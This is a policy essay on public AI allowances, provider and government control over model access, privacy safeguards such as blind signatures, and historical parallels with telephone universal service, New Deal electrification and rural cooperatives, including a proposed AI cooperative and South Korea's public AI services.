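Companies often call it "democratization" when more people can use their AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects that users get broad access but no say in how the system is designed or run. The owner still controls the system and leases access to it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that part of a provider's power is its ability to restrict a model and change the terms, and that explaining how the model works does not remove this ability.

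If a benefits office used AI to flag suspected fraud, a claimant with an AI allowance could write a better appeal, but she still couldn't decide whether the office should use the system or which decisions a person should make. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes a demanding test for public consultation: whether the risks people raise lead to changes in a system's design or to its suspension.

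According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), concentrated power is most harmful when people can't understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate conditions or change providers. A portable allowance mainly helps with changing providers. Switching can still be hard, because a person who leaves an assistant after a year may lose its memory of her medical history, business and unfinished paperwork.

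The program could attach conditions to its money, as the FCC did when it required subsidized phone companies to offer broadband. Providers might have to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model and let people take their records to a competitor. A universal $5 allowance would be worth billions of dollars a year to providers, so they would have good reason to accept these conditions. The conditions would give the public some control through the government, which is useful as long as the government stays accountable.

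### Models that stay out of reach

A company can give the public and a small group different access to the same model, as Anthropic has done. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, which was available to fewer users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic routed Fable users' questions on certain dangerous topics to an older model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the newer Mythos 5.1 was still limited to approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

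Most people lose little under this arrangement, since a tenant doesn't need help finding software flaws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold the users of powerful systems to account.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the gap to grow because fear of misuse, a shortage of computing power and the US government's own interests will restrict access to frontier models. New models might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, and to everyone else months later, often with too few tokens to use them well. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an allowance can equalize countries or large companies, though the delay matters less for an ordinary task such as a benefit application.

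In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study. He wants an open research commons with enough computing power for frontier work. This would let more people check the companies' claims, which a consumer allowance would not. The commons would also need controls on dangerous work, so somebody would still have to decide who could use it.

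### Dependence and surveillance

The more useful a public AI service becomes, the more harm its sudden loss would do. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which it restored about two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. For a business that ran its bookkeeping on Fable, it mattered most that a government could turn the model off. An allowance that people can spend with several providers would reduce the harm from such a suspension, unless the government restricted all of them at once.

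Companies can cut off customers too. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI stopped supplying models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November after SpaceX bought it, citing earlier breaches of contract. A universal service obligation could forbid a certified provider from dropping eligible users without good cause, much as a phone company must serve everyone in its area. Such a duty would be harder to apply when one company supplies a competitor.

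Surveillance is a more serious danger with AI than with electricity. A meter records how much power a house uses, while an AI service may hold a person's medical questions, draft complaints and political doubts. If the allowance is tied to a verified identity, officials could in principle see who asks for help against the government. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states with advanced AI could predict and prevent protest long before it happened, and these records would help them do that.

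"Blind signatures", which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s, could partly protect the privacy of people who use vouchers for AI. They work somewhat like a stamp pressed through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An agency could check that someone was eligible and sign her digital voucher without seeing its serial number. When she spent it, the provider could confirm that the signature was real, but neither the provider nor the agency could connect the voucher to her name. The provider would still see what she wrote, so the law would also have to limit how long providers could keep conversations and who could demand them.

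### When "universal service" meant one company

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and promoted the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". In his 1997 book *Universal Service*, Milton Mueller argues that the slogan meant a single telephone system in which every subscriber could call every other, though it sounds like a promise of a telephone in every home.

At the time, many American cities had two telephone companies that did not connect with each other. In a town where 500 people subscribed only to AT&T's Bell company, 400 only to its rival, and 100 to both, a Bell customer could reach 599 people, and a shop that wanted to hear from everyone would have to pay for two telephones. Vail proposed combining the systems under one company and accepting regulation in return.

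Mueller thinks the rivalry did much to spread the telephone. The country had fewer than 300,000 telephones when Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. By 1907 it had about 6 million, and independent companies ran nearly half of them. Bell and the independents each gained by signing up people the other had ignored, including farmers. The promise of a universal system then helped justify mergers, and in 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them. In Mueller's account, the idea that universal service meant affordable telephones for everyone became prominent only in the 1970s, when AT&T used it to defend its monopoly against new competitors.

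Vail was solving a real problem, since needing two telephones on unconnected networks was a nuisance. But regulators could have required the companies to connect their networks, as they did later. A would-be AI monopolist has a weaker excuse, because people who use different chatbots don't need them to connect. Today a company or government is more likely to appeal to safety, arguing that only one trusted supplier can serve everyone without letting dangerous abilities spread. Drago and Laine expect a disaster to make such proposals popular, so they want to invest beforehand in defenses such as better cybersecurity and pandemic monitoring.

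### Loans for farmers and a breakup for utilities

The New Deal combined new suppliers with limits on the existing ones. In 1932 eight holding companies controlled about 73% of the privately owned electricity industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and by stacking them in layers, a few investors could control a great deal with very little money. Suppose a utility worth $100 million has $20 million in voting shares, with the rest financed by bonds and non-voting shares. An investor can control it by buying just over half of the voting shares, for about $10 million. If a holding company buys those shares and is financed in the same way, an investor can control both companies with about $1 million, or with about $100,000 if there is another layer on top.

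President Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935, three months after he created the REA. The act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and eventually limited most of them to a single connected system. Between 1938 and 1958, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18. The same legislation also let federal regulators control the price of wholesale electricity sold across state lines, which mattered to cooperatives that bought power from private companies.

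It is hard to tell how much the breakup helped farmers, because cheap loans, wartime demand and cheaper lines arrived in the same decades. But the loans connected people whom utilities had left out, while the holding company law limited what the utilities' owners could control. If the government had only paid the utilities to serve farms, more farms would have had electricity, but the holding companies would also have had more customers.

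Most of the telephone fund's money works more like that hypothetical subsidy. A household that receives Lifeline's $9.25 a month for 25 years gets $2,775 in discounts and owns no part of the network. In that time, the farmers of Douglas County could repay their $50,000 loan and own 56 miles of line. Ownership gave them a vote on prices and managers, although few members of electric cooperatives vote and Black members have often had little representation on boards. It also let regulators compare costs, so power companies had more trouble defending their own estimates once cooperatives were building cheaper lines.

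### Could an AI cooperative be independent?

A plan by lesaker would apply the cooperative model to AI in rural South Carolina. Members would each have one vote and share a small server running open-weight models for farms, schools, clinics and local governments. The project would cost $75,000 to $95,000 in the first year and $30,000 to $40,000 a year after that. By comparison, the plan puts commercial services for 60 professional users at more than $120,000 a year.

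The comparison depends heavily on which commercial service members would otherwise use. Averaged over five years, the cooperative would cost $39,000 to $51,000 a year. It would need about 160 to 210 members to match the price of individual $20 monthly subscriptions, and it could never be cheaper for members who only need free chat. The estimated running costs also look low for an organization with a general manager and four departments. An AI cooperative makes more sense for a clinic that can't send records elsewhere, or for towns that want a service no company can withdraw.

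An AI cooperative would still depend on others, as early electric cooperatives depended on private power plants. The plan relies on consumer graphics cards and on models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If Meta stopped publishing models, the cooperative could keep using the one it had downloaded, though that model would slowly fall behind. This is an advantage over electric cooperatives, which lost power if their supplier cut them off. But the supply of new models is uncertain. Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Z.ai recently made its best open-weight model subject to a review tied to $10 billion in revenue for companies that host it. A small cooperative should be well below that limit, but the next model could come with stricter terms.

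Electric cooperatives gained bargaining power by building power plants together. AI cooperatives could similarly train a shared model. lesaker estimates that training one from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars, and says the country's 890 rural electric cooperatives serve about 42 million people. A $50 million model would cost about $1.20 per person. It would be far behind the frontier, but the ability to build one would make it harder for a supplier to impose bad terms. Cooperatives could not make their own chips, even as a group, because even the largest AI companies depend on a few manufacturers. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs.

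### Who gains power in South Korea?

South Korea's design takes some power away from American AI companies. If the US government again barred foreigners from an American model, Koreans would still have a service based on Korean models. Each operator must also send some of its work to other Korean developers, which spreads money and experience among more companies. The country still depends on an American company for hardware, since the state's 512 processors come from Nvidia.

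Most of the power that American companies lose in the country goes to large domestic firms and the state. The government chose the three operators, supports them with processors and money, and controls the links to public records that their agents need. Each of these decisions has a sensible purpose, but an operator that depends so heavily on the ministry may hesitate to offer an agent that helps people challenge it.

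Users will have three public services to choose from and can keep using foreign ones. This choice protects them, and President Lee's proposed coupons would strengthen that protection. But users will not own shares in the public services, elect their managers or vote on their rules, except indirectly through national elections. If the government withdraws as planned once the market can sustain itself, the companies will keep the customers and all the data their assistants have collected about them, unless the ministry first requires the companies to let people take that data elsewhere.
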